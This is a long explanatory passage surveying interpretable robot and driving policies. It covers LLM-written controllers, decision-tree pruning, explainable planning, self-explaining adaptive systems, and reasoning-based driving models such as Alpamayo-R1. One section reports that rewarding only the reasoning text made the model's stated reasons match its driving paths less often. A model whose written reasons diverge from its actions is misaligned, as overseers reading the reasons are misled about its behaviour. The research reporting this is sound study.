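The language model writes $\phi$, a list of quantities to compute from the observation $o$ and the time $t$. For half-cheetah there are 14, including the height of the body, the forward speed, and a sine wave that can act as a clock for the stride. The hat on $\phi$ means the program rescales these quantities to a comparable size. The matrix $W$ holds a weight for each quantity and each motor, and "clip" limits the result to the strongest force the motors allow. An optimizer finds $W$ by trying random changes to the weights and measuring the return. The language model writes several lists without seeing how any of them scores, so it doesn't revise them, and the method keeps the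 best of the fitted controllers.

The half-cheetah has six motors, so its controller has $6 \times 14 = 84$ weights. The controller's return is about 3,959, close to the 4,014 of VIPER's 9,757-node tree, although the two experiments may have used different versions of the task. The controller is much smaller than the tree, and every quantity in it has a meaning. Its actions are still hard to predict, because a person would have to add up 14 products for each motor command.

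### Refitting the numbers or rewriting the program

There are two ways to adapt a readable policy: refitting, which changes only its numbers, and rewriting, which changes its structure. Refitting is much easier for a reader to follow because the rules keep their form and only the thresholds change. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well refitting alone works in Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes by tapping to make it flap upward.

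They produced three programs for the normal game and then changed its physics in eight ways, altering gravity, drag, the strength of a flap, the speed of the pipes or the width of the gap. A program passed if the bird survived 20,000 steps. All three passed without adaptation under four of the changes: stronger gravity, gravity that grew stronger partway through, drag that rose with speed, and a narrower gap. This is plausible given the one program they print in full, which measures the gap between the pipes at every step and steers by the result, so a narrower gap only changes the value of an input it already uses.

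When an unchanged program failed, Ahmed and colleagues refitted its numbers by letting it play in the changed game, without calling the language model again. Refitting restored full survival in three of the five failures they counted and improved the other two, though neither reached the limit.

Reversed gravity was the exception, where refitting did not restore successful play. The printed program makes the bird flap when it is too low. If gravity pulls upward and a flap pushes down, the bird has to flap when it is too high. Refitting can move the threshold for "too low", but it cannot reverse the comparison, so someone has to rewrite the rule. Ahmed and colleagues say this case needs a structural change, but they do not report a rewritten program that solves it.

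Rewriting can go wrong more easily. In the Atari experiments, 72% of the 360 episodes scored below the best program already found in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the previous episode. All the programs ran without crashing, so only the score showed that something was wrong. In half of the runs, the best program appeared by about the fifth of the 20 episodes.

In a game, a bad revision wastes only one episode, and the stored program is still available. A delivery robot that tried out its revisions on the street would spend most of its time running programs worse than the one it already had. Each new version therefore has to be tested before it goes into service, in conditions that resemble the changed environment. Keeping the best old version is a weaker safeguard when the environment changes, because its high score may come from conditions that no longer hold.

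### Writing a policy from the environment's source code

Telling the language model how the environment works can reduce the number of trials it needs. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the simulator's source code, which they call a "readable world model", to a coding agent (a language model that can read files and run programs). The agent studied the code, wrote a policy, and revised it after test runs. In 15 of 16 tasks, the policies beat standard reinforcement learning methods that learn without a model of the environment. In a small grid puzzle that requires fetching a key and opening a door, the coding agent reached the target after 1,789 steps of interaction, while the strongest reinforcement learning method took 400,000.

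Some of the resulting rules are easy to follow. In a battle from the strategy game StarCraft, units called Stalkers shoot from a distance and units called Zealots fight up close. The policy makes a Stalker retreat if the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, and raises that distance to 5.7 for a few steps after the Stalker has fired. Other policies are also programs, but they are hard to understand. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the coding agent used recorded data to build a statistical model that predicts motor commands from observed states. The code may be short, but a person who reads it learns little about what the robot will do.

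Zhang and colleagues also tested rewriting by changing the environment and letting the coding agent revise the old policy once, using the new source code but no test runs. The table gives average success rates, or win rates for StarCraft.

| Environment and change | Old policy | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Four grid puzzles, wider or narrower view | 0–11% | 99–100% |
| Grid with moving obstacles, three new layouts | 15–84% | 100% |
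| StarCraft, 8 units against 9, shorter sight | 4% | 2% |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9, longer sight | 98% | 71% |
| StarCraft, mixed units, shorter sight | 6% | 34% |
| StarCraft, 10 units against 11 | Would not run | 94% |
| StarCraft, 5 units against 6 | Would not run | 14% |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | Would not run | 0% |

The grid results are impressive, but the first row partly reflects a simple repair, because the old policies expected observations of a certain size and failed when that size changed. In StarCraft, where the new situation often called for different tactics, one rewrite from the source code was rarely enough, and when the sight range was longer, the rewrite damaged a policy that had been working well. The coding agent could not try its revisions in these tests, so the results show only what it can do by reading.

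The main limit outside simulators is that a street or a warehouse has no source code. Zhang and colleagues suggest using digital twins, detailed simulations of real places, but note that a policy may be unreliable if the simulation differs from reality. A changing environment makes such differences more likely, because someone has to notice each change and update the simulation before the coding agent can read about it. However, agents that had only a description of the task and feedback from play did as well as or better than agents with the source code in 8 of the 16 tasks.

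### Making a policy smaller and recording each cut

A policy tends to grow as people revise it, and decision trees copied from neural networks are often too large from the start. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 endpoints and prune them gradually. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones, and measures the reward the smaller tree earns. If the reward falls too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs.

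Each accepted cut is recorded with its measured effect, so a reader can see which branch each step removed and how that affected performance. In a simulated moon landing, the original tree earned an average reward of 237 with 1,024 endpoints, and a version with 32 endpoints still earned 206. The reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, since a version with 126 endpoints earned only 164. Rewards also varied a lot between landings, so small differences mean little.

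The same kind of record would suit a policy that adapts, because it ties every edit to a reason and a result. Ringer and Tokic used it only to simplify policies in environments that stayed the same. Their pruning rule would be risky in an environment that changes. A branch for dark traffic lights gets almost no visits in a normal month, and removing it does not lower the reward in a test without a power cut. The reward check protects a rare branch only if the test includes the situation that branch handles. Ringer and Tokic also did not ask anyone to read the trees. They measured readability by the number of endpoints, and they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one.

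### The objection from perception

Most of these policies start from information that someone has already made readable. VIPER's Pong tree receives positions and speeds, NDPS receives sensor readings, and Code to Control receives a list of objects. A car or a robot must extract this information from camera images, usually with a neural network that nobody can read. Critics can therefore argue that readable rules only move the problem into that network, as with the earlier rule that begins with "junction clear".

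Bastani and colleagues think the restriction to named quantities is reasonable for safety-critical systems. Proving that a policy is safe requires a model of how the environment behaves, and that model has to be written in terms of positions and speeds anyway. This is a fair defense of their proofs, but it doesn't show that the positions and speeds that reach the policy are correct.

A more practical reply is that people can check perception separately if it outputs named objects. A person can compare "ball at the left edge" with the picture, but can't tell whether a motor command was right just by looking at it. Grandien and colleagues checked an object extractor trained without labels in this way and found that it often mistook trees for the player in a skiing game. That fault would be hard to find in a network that goes straight from pixels to actions.

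The rules' scores also depend on this stage. In Pong, the best rules scored 15.0 with the true positions of the objects and 14.4 with the learned extractor. In a boxing game, where the figures change shape as they punch, the best scores were 91.2 with true positions and 51.8 with the extractor. The boxing rules may be perfectly clear either way, but the extractor often gives them false information.

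Naming the concepts takes work too, and someone has to do it again if the environment changes enough. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, which automates this step. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, processes sample frames and lists the features that matter for the decision. For the skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. The model then writes code that computes the features from an outline of each object in the frame. That code is too slow for training, so iTRACE trains a small neural network to reproduce its output. A decision tree then chooses the action from the features.

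iTRACE narrows the objection but does not eliminate it. The small network is unreadable, but each of its outputs has a name and can be compared with a value from the slower code. That comparison is only as reliable as the code, which relies on another neural network to outline the objects.

Adaptation makes the objection more serious. Engineers may retrain the perception network for new lighting or a new camera without changing any rules. The policy looks the same to its reader, but "junction clear" may now be true in different situations. A record of edits to the rules would not show this change. People who rely on readable rules therefore also need to retest the perception stage on scenes from the new conditions after each update.

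## Second view: leave the policy as it is and explain each change

Supporters of the second view let the policy take whatever form performs best and explain each change to it, because readable policies can perform worse and often depend on perception systems that people can't read. They argue that someone who already has a working idea of what a system does needs to know only what has changed and why.

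Explaining a change can take far fewer words than explaining the whole policy. In the 60-rule version of the warehouse example, only five rules change when one condition flips. Someone who knew in December 2025 how a Waymo treated a dark traffic light would need to learn only that cars with the new blackout marker no longer wait for a remote worker.

That sentence helps only people who knew the old behavior, and how far they can trust it depends on where it comes from.

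### Explaining why a plan changed

Planners can give fairly reliable reasons for a change. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It uses a model, usually written by people, that lists each action's effects and preconditions (what must be true before the system can take that action).

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people ask about a planner's behavior. Four are about the plan: why it includes an action, why it leaves out an alternative, why it is cheaper or safer than the alternative, and why the system can't do something. The other two come up while the system carries out the plan: "Why do I need to replan at this point?" and "Why do I not need to replan at this point?"

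Fox and colleagues assume that people who ask such a question want knowledge that the system has and they lack. "Because it got me closer to the goal" therefore doesn't answer the question, since they already knew that. The planner's internal scores don't help either. A good answer to the first replanning question names something the plan relied on that has turned out to be false.

ROSPlan, a software framework that runs planners on robots, can find that answer with a filter. Once it has a plan, it collects the preconditions of all the actions and keeps those that the model treats as fixed facts, such as which places have a path between them:

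$$\text{filter} = \text{fixed facts} \;\cap \bigcup_{a \,\in\, \text{plan}} \text{preconditions}(a)$$

It then compares each new observation with the filter. If an observation contradicts something in the filter, ROSPlan notifies the planner.

Fox and colleagues show this with an underwater robot on an inspection mission. At time 215 in its plan, the robot observed that there was no path between two points it was due to travel between at time 401. The filter contained that path, so the system detected the need to replan, and the reason for it, well in advance. This explanation is faithful because the check that triggers replanning also supplies the reason.

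The filter explains why the old plan failed, but not why the new plan is better than another. For that, Fox and colleagues suggest forcing the planner to use the person's alternative and comparing the results. In one example, two rovers collect samples and take pictures, and a person asks why Rover 1 didn't take a rock sample that the plan assigned to Rover 0. When the researchers removed that action from Rover 0's options and planned again, the mission took 63 time units instead of 53. They concede that this answer is not very satisfactory, because it doesn't explain why Rover 1 ends up doing everything. Rover 0 cannot reach the other sampling site and does not carry the right camera, so the rock sample is the only job it can do.

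The filter also helps explain why the system does not need to replan. If a change contradicts nothing in the filter, it has not broken any fixed condition of the plan. But the filter doesn't cover delays, such as a current that slows the robot, and Fox and colleagues leave these to research on schedules with uncertain durations. It doesn't cover improvements either. If a shorter passage opens, no precondition fails, so the robot keeps following a plan that is no longer the best.

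### Correcting the person's picture of the world

A true reason can still leave people puzzled if they are wrong about something else. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines an explanation as a correction to what a person believes. The robot has a model of the task, $\mathcal{M}^R$, and the person has another, $\mathcal{M}^H$. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in its own model but may look wasteful or impossible in the person's.

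An explanation is a set of corrections that moves the person's model closer to the robot's and produces a new model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is now the cheapest one in the person's model too:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The system looks for the smallest complete explanation by trying single corrections first, then pairs, and so on.

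Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. To someone who doesn't know this, the arm movement looks pointless. Explaining that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan sensible to them.

An invented example shows how this works when a corridor is blocked. A robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a packing area. The main corridor takes 40 seconds, the side corridor 60, and the loading bay 90. The side corridor has a step that the robot cannot climb, and someone moved the robot's charger last week. A worker in the packing area knows neither fact, but this doesn't matter while the robot uses the main corridor, as the worker expects.

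One morning, pallets block the main corridor and the robot arrives through the loading bay. The table shows what the worker would expect after different corrections.

| What the system tells the worker | Route the worker now expects | Does the loading bay make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Main corridor, 40 seconds | No |
| Pallets block the main corridor | Side corridor, 60 seconds | No |
| The side corridor has a step | Main corridor, 40 seconds | No |
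| Both | Loading bay, 90 seconds | Yes |

The smallest complete explanation has two corrections. It leaves out the charger, which has no effect on the route. Mentioning only the pallets is not enough, even though nothing else changed that morning, because the blockage made an old gap in the worker's knowledge relevant.

To find this explanation, the system needs an accurate model of what the worker believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. If the system instead used the robot's own model from before the change to represent the worker's beliefs, it would mention only the pallets, because that model already includes the step. The worker would then wonder why the robot didn't use the side corridor.

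A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns something else. Suppose someone has accepted that Fetch must tuck in its arm, and then finds out that it must also crouch. If they don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso, they will expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that stays complete no matter which other differences between the two models the person later discovers. This kind of explanation still doesn't protect against later changes in the environment.

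They tested their method on standard planning problems with simulated people, whose models they made by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanations needed only two or three corrections. But on one problem, the search for the smallest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A robot in a corridor could not wait that long, although a single new obstacle would normally add only one difference.

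### Software that records its reasons

Engineers of self-adaptive software can instead build the system to record the reasons for each change. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a managed system does the work and a managing system adjusts it. The managing system repeatedly monitors conditions, analyzes whether they call for a change, plans the change, and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. Because adaptation is a separate step with its own inputs, the software can log what caused each change.

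*Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, by Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, illustrates this with an imagined robot vacuum cleaner. It can clean at night, when electricity is cheap but someone might trip over it, or when the apartment is empty, which is safer but may cost more. Its designers choose night cleaning, assuming there is no tripping hazard. The robot can't check that directly, so the designers break the assumption down into two conditions the robot can check: the light level stays constant, and nothing bumps into the robot. If a light comes on, the assumption fails and the robot switches to cleaning when the apartment is empty.

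Some time later, the owners notice that the robot costs more to run than they expected. It can explain that it has to avoid tripping people, and that it couldn't clean at night because the occupants often woke up and turned on the lights. The owners understand this but still want lower bills. The developers look at the robot's history and change its strategy so that after an interruption it tries again the next night before giving up on night cleaning. So the explanation helps people change the system as well as understand it.

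Bencomo and colleagues summarize such an explanation as "why = {what, how, history}". They applied it to GridStix, a network of sensors that predicts floods. Its designers had assumed that Bluetooth would be too unreliable when the river was high, so the sensors used WiFi, which needs more power. In simulations based on data from the River Ribble in England, a version that monitored this assumption lasted about 250 hours at 30% cloud cover, compared with about 180 hours for the original. The explanation has these parts:

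- What: the network ran for longer.
- How: it replaced WiFi with Bluetooth when the river was high or in flood.
- History: over the minimum test period, Bluetooth had left no more sensors cut off than WiFi.

Together these show that the change happened because the assumption that Bluetooth was too risky had turned out to be false. As with the planner's filter, the explanation uses the same information that triggered the change, so it is faithful about the trigger, but it can still be wrong about what happened in the world. If a timer turned on the lamp, the vacuum cleaner's explanation would correctly cite the rise in light level but wrongly attribute it to someone waking up.

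A stored history can also show that a system should have changed but didn't. In *History-Aware Explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues added a database to the adaptation loop that records the system's state, its decisions and the observations behind them at each time step. They tested it on a simulated network that copies data between servers. The network could use a cheap, fast layout or a more reliable one with redundant links, and it had targets for cost, reliability and performance.

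From step 324, the network began to lose data packets and its reliability fell below target. It kept choosing the lower-cost layout anyway, because its settings gave too little weight to reliability. At step 646, a user who had looked at the history gave reliability a higher priority. Average reliability then rose above its target, while cost and performance still met theirs. The history made the problem easy to diagnose, but someone still had to look at it, and in this run the problem lasted 322 steps. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues note that the only people who evaluated the explanations were their own team members who had developed the network software.

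### When an explanation is worth the delay

If operators had to approve or understand every change, they could slow the system down at the worst moment. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) treats an explanation as one more action that the system can plan. It weighs how much the explanation would help the operator take part in the adaptation against drawbacks such as delay. Its example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar calculation to industrial equipment and includes the risk that the operator makes a bad judgment.

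A simplified version shows what the calculation depends on. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the operator makes the right decision without an explanation, $p_1$ the probability with one, $L$ the loss from a wrong decision, and $c$ the cost of the delay. The explanation is worth giving if

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,L > c$$

Suppose a wrong decision about a website attack costs $10,000, and an explanation raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.7 to 0.9. The explanation is worth $2,000. If reading it takes three minutes and each minute of delay costs $400, the delay costs $1,200, so the system should explain before acting. If each minute costs $1,000, the delay costs $3,000, so the system should act first and explain later. For an operator who has seen ten similar attacks, the explanation might raise the chance of a correct decision only from 0.9 to 0.91, which would make it worth $100.

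The difference $p_1 - p_0$ is the hardest part to estimate. It depends on what the operator already knows, information that model reconciliation also requires. A system could estimate it from past decisions, but these are least informative when the environment has just changed in a new way. The formula also covers only the current decision. An explanation that isn't worth the delay now may still improve the operator's mental model and so help with later decisions.

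### Comparing a learned policy before and after an update

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no list of preconditions or assumptions to report. People can still compare what it did before an update with what it does afterwards. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that finds informative differences between two policies. It works as follows:

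1. Let one agent, the leader, act in a simulator. In every state, ask the other agent which action it would have taken.
2. When the two choose different actions, save the state. Let the second agent continue from there on its own for a few steps, and record where it ends up.
3. Return to the saved state and let the leader continue until the next disagreement.
4. Repeat the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.
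5. Rank the disagreements by importance, remove near-duplicates, and show people the top five as short video clips with both agents on the screen.

The importance of a disagreement depends on how different its results are. Each agent has estimates of how good a state is, which the algorithm rescales so that they run from 0 to 1. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the sum of the two agents' estimates. If the leader ends up in state $s_1$ and the other agent in state $s_2$, the importance is

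$$\lvert V(s_1) - V(s_2) \rvert$$

If one car passes a truck on the left and another passes it on the right, they disagree, but they soon reach equally good positions. The importance of the disagreement is then close to zero, so the clip doesn't appear.

Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people recruited online, who had to say which of two agents was better at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. One group saw clips from DISAGREEMENTS. The other saw a separate set of clips for each agent, from an earlier method called HIGHLIGHTS that picks the moments when an agent's choice matters most to its own score. People compared every pair among three agents, whose average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000.

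The group that saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. People who saw separate clips often failed to identify the better agent, even when its average score was twice as high. Some of them thought the best agent was indecisive, possibly because one of its clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. Separate clips can mislead in this way because they don't show what the other agent would have done in the same place.

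In a second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a highway and said which agent had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. The advantage of DISAGREEMENTS was less clear here. It did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For one question in the other comparison, it did somewhat worse, though not significantly. Most participants found the two methods equally helpful. So there is good evidence that DISAGREEMENTS clips help people choose the better agent, but weaker evidence that they help people learn how two agents differ, which is what people usually need after an update.

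Developers could explain an update by running the algorithm with the old and new versions of a policy as the two agents. The Frogger study comes close to this, because two of its agents had the same settings and differed only in how long they were trained (1,000 and 2,000 episodes). But both agents had the same environment, and a changed environment causes a problem for the ranking.

In Balloch's test world, where the blue key replaces the yellow one, the old version might give a value of 0.9 to holding the yellow key and 0.1 to holding the blue one, and the new version might give the opposite values. The two versions' values would then add up to 1.0 for either key, so the formula would give this disagreement an importance of zero, even though the update was meant to produce it. The formula works well when both versions agree about which outcome is better, but a change in the environment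 is likely to make the old version's estimates wrong. A simple fix would be to rank disagreements by the new version's estimates alone, which gives this one an importance of 0.8.

Developers would also have to choose which environment to run the comparison in. They could use the changed environment to see what the update improved, or the old one to see whether the update made the policy worse there, which matters if the old conditions might return. Either way, they need a simulator and a stored copy of the old policy.

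The clips show where two versions differ, but not why. One way to look for reasons is to ask what would have to be different for the policy to choose another action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests four methods that do this for a policy that moves rental bikes between five simulated stations. For example, an explanation might be that the policy would have sent the bikes elsewhere if a certain station had been fuller.

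Three of the methods search a simulator for such a situation, taking 35 to 191 seconds per explanation on average. The fourth uses a neural network that took about 16 hours to train and then produced each explanation in less than a millisecond. However, only 82% of its situations were plausible, while the rest broke basic constraints such as the number of bikes a station can hold. The policy stayed fixed throughout these tests. Because the fast method learns from records of the policy's choices, developers would probably have to train it again after each update. If the policy changed every night, the fast explanations would then be available for only about eight hours a day.

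### Explaining a change in the data

Another approach uses the data to explain what changed in the world, without looking at the policy. Machine learning researchers call a change in the process that produces data "concept drift". Fabian Hinder and colleagues explain drift by training a model to predict when an observation was made, for example before or after a certain date. If the model does better than chance, something has changed, and standard methods for explaining a model's predictions can show which features those predictions relied on. For a warehouse robot, the explanation might be that the floor now reflects more light than it did last month.

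Explaining a change by comparing the data from before and after it works well when the system's actions don't affect the data it receives. But a robot partly chooses what it observes. Suppose a warehouse robot often uses an aisle with a wet floor, and wet floors make up 20% of its readings. After an update, it avoids that aisle and the share falls to 2%. Comparing the two sets of readings would suggest that the warehouse has become drier, when only the robot's policy has changed.

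It is more informative to compare the outcomes of the same action in the same situation, which the dynamics term $p(s' \mid s, a)$ describes. If the robot now needs twice the distance to brake on a wet floor, the floor or the robot has changed, whatever route the robot prefers. But a robot that avoids wet floors stops collecting the data for this comparison. A wet aisle could dry out or get worse, and the robot's records would not show it.

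An explanation of drift also doesn't show whether the change affects any decision. The brighter floor, for example, may not change what the robot does. To find out, developers could feed the old and new observations to the same policy and check whether its actions differ.

### Changes that nobody detects or has words for

All of these methods need a trigger for the explanation and a model in which to express it. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) makes both explicit in a loop for self-explaining systems. The system monitors its behavior, analyzes whether someone needs an explanation, builds one from an "explanation model", and delivers it. The explanation model can be a fault tree, which connects observations with possible causes, or a state machine, which describes the system's states and the events that move it between them.

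With some kinds of adaptation, it is not obvious when to compare a policy's old and new behavior. Engineers who install a new version of a policy know when to run the comparison, but a recurrent network that adapts within its running memory has no new version. Developers could compare the network's choices with those it would make with an earlier copy of its memory, but they would have to do this constantly or guess when to do it.

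A system may detect a change but describe it wrongly because its model has no suitable term. In the earlier example, plastic pellets cover a warehouse floor. A planner whose model can represent paths only as open or blocked might record the aisle as blocked after the robot fails to get through. Its explanation for the new route would be faithful, since this entry did cause the robot to replan, but a worker who looked for an obstacle would find none. Waymo's cars may have had a similar problem during the power cut. "Waiting for confirmation" would have been a true explanation for many of the stops, but it leaves out the important change, that confirmations had become slow.

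Bencomo and colleagues limit their method for this reason. They distinguish foreseen changes, foreseeable changes that designers can at least mark as uncertain, and unforeseen changes, which they set aside as a different order of challenge. Their systems also choose from a fixed set of strategies. People can therefore expect good explanations mainly for changes the designers had partly thought of. These may well be most of the changes in a warehouse, but probably a smaller share of those on city streets.

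There is little practical evidence either way. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches to self-explanation are still only concepts and that there is no agreed standard for evaluating them.

Even if every explanation of a change is correct, people have to keep track of them all, because each one describes a difference from what came before. A worker who returns from two weeks of vacation may find 30 short explanations, some of which cancel or modify earlier ones. Reading a description of the current policy might be quicker, but under this view there may be no readable policy to describe.

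## Third view: use a large learned model and interpret its written reasoning or its internal activity

Supporters of the third view worry most about situations that a system's designers did not foresee, and they argue that only large learned models can handle them. These models learn from far more images and text than engineers could turn into rules. Nobody can read such a model's policy directly, so supporters of this view try to understand its decisions from the reasoning it writes before it acts and from the activity inside its network.

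### The case for large models

A network that only copies human drivers may have few examples of how to handle a fallen tree in its lane, even if it learns from a very large collection of driving recordings. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model built by the chip company NVIDIA, attributes the poor performance of such networks in rare and dangerous situations to this lack of examples. NVIDIA instead starts with a vision-language model, which has already learned a lot about everyday objects, and then teaches it to drive. NVIDIA (2026) makes a similar case for mobile robots, which it expects to need reasoning models more as their tasks and surroundings become more varied.

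Some evidence suggests that larger models predict a human driver's path more accurately. NVIDIA compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by measuring how far their predicted paths were from the one the driver took. The largest model's error was 11% lower than the smallest's. With the amount of training held fixed, increasing the driving data from 100,000 to 500,000 video clips cut the error by 13%, but increasing it from 500,000 to 2 million cut it by less than 1%.

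However, a much smaller network has since outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents this network, a policy that produces no written reasoning and has 68 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the smallest model in NVIDIA's comparison. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, while NVIDIA used 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

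KE:SAI's training method focuses on avoiding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but are not the reason it is right. For example, a car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later so well that a network may learn to maintain that speed, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI therefore withheld the speed until the network had learned to interpret the images.

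This result weakens the claim that good driving requires a large model, but it doesn't refute the claim about unforeseen situations. AlpaSim reconstructs its scenes from recorded drives, and about seven hours of KE:SAI's training data came from the simulator's training scenes. A policy can do well in AlpaSim without handling anything that no recording contains. The same limit applies to NVIDIA's own results in AlpaSim.

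### How a driving model produces reasoning and an action

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs actions. Some of these models write out their reasoning first. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a model as a policy with two steps:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $z$ is the written reasoning, and $a$ is the action, which for a car is its path over the next few seconds. The model first writes $z$ from $o$, then produces $a$ from both $o$ and $z$.

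Foutter and colleagues use the fallen tree as an example. The written reasoning might be that a tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, and the car may cross the line between them because it is dashed. The car then changes lanes. Without the tree, it should go straight on.

Some invented numbers show what a passenger can learn from the text. With the tree in view, suppose the model writes that a tree blocks the lane 90% of the time and that the road is clear 10% of the time. After the correct text, it changes lanes with probability 0.95, and after the mistaken text with probability 0.30. Its overall probability of changing lanes is

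$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.885$$

In this case, the text is very informative about what the car will do. But $o$ also appears in the first factor of the formula, so the action can depend on the images directly. If the model changed lanes with probability 0.95 after either text, it would avoid the tree slightly more often, but the text would not help anyone predict what the car would do. The formula allows both possibilities, and only tests can show which a real model is closer to.

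### Teaching a model to drive and give reasons

Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and videos of the physical world. NVIDIA then trained Alpamayo-R1 in three stages.

1. **Actions.** The model learns to describe a path as 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, with an acceleration and a curvature for each. Writing out these 128 numbers one by one would be too slow in traffic, so NVIDIA also trains a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in a few steps, using the large model's internal state after that model has processed the images and written its reasoning.

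2. **Reasons.** The model learns to imitate examples from 700,000 video clips, each labeled with a driving decision and its causes. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, wrote most of the labels. Earlier collections of driving explanations often contained vague advice to be careful, or irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. NVIDIA's labels may include only causes that influenced the decision. They must also come from the two seconds of video before it, so that a label can't cite something that had not happened yet.

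3. **Trial and error.** The model produces several texts and paths for the same scene and receives a reward for each. One part of the reward comes from another large model, which grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A second part comes from a simple program, which gives 1 if the path does what the text describes and 0 if it does not. A third part rewards paths that are safe, smooth and close to the human driver's.

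The last stage can correct serious omissions. In one scene, the model first wrote that it was following a red car on a wet road and did not mention construction barriers. After training with the reward for reasoning, it wrote that it was moving right to avoid the barriers.

The table shows how the different rewards affected a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Grade for reasoning (0–5) | Match between text and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
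|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, match and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the text improved but the car was less likely to do what the text described. A developer who read only the text would have thought the model had become easier to understand. Adding the second reward fixed much of this problem, but about one path in six still failed the check (a score of 0.83).

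Learning to give reasons also seems to improve the driving, mostly in hard situations. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same clips without the reasoning. With the reasoning, the average error of the predicted path fell from 0.83 to 0.79 meters on ordinary scenes and from 0.99 to 0.87 meters on difficult ones. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. Close encounters fell only from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. NVIDIA also tried the model in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention.

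These comparisons don't show whether the car benefits from writing its reasons while it drives or only from training on written reasons. This matters for interpretability because, if only the training helps, developers could remove the text from the finished system without making it drive worse.

### Reasons that nobody put on a list

Supporters expect language to cover unforeseen situations because words can combine in new ways. A planner that can record a path only as open or blocked cannot represent the plastic pellets on the warehouse floor, but a model that writes English can mention them. For its labels, NVIDIA suggests types of causes, such as traffic lights, construction work or a pedestrian about to cross, but labelers can add anything else that influenced the decision.

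The decisions come from a fixed list of 15, seven for speed and eight for steering. For the fallen tree, the list includes a lane change or a brief move across the lane line to get around an obstacle, but it has nothing for backing out of a flooded street. The program that compares text and path gives no reward if it can't find a listed decision in the text, so training discourages the model from describing unlisted maneuvers. The model can therefore express new reasons much more freely than new decisions.

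Alpamayo-R1 also bases each decision on only the last two seconds. During a power cut, such a model could write that a traffic light is dark, but two seconds of video can't show that remote workers have been slow to respond for the past hour. Engineers would have to provide this information as an extra input, like Waymo's blackout marker, or retrain the model.

### Less writing on the road

Writing out reasoning takes time. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to make a decision on a powerful graphics card, and it spends 70 of these writing about 40 words or parts of words. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a newer model with 2 billion parameters that has to run on a computer inside the car. It writes reasoning only when needed, which saves computing power during routine driving.

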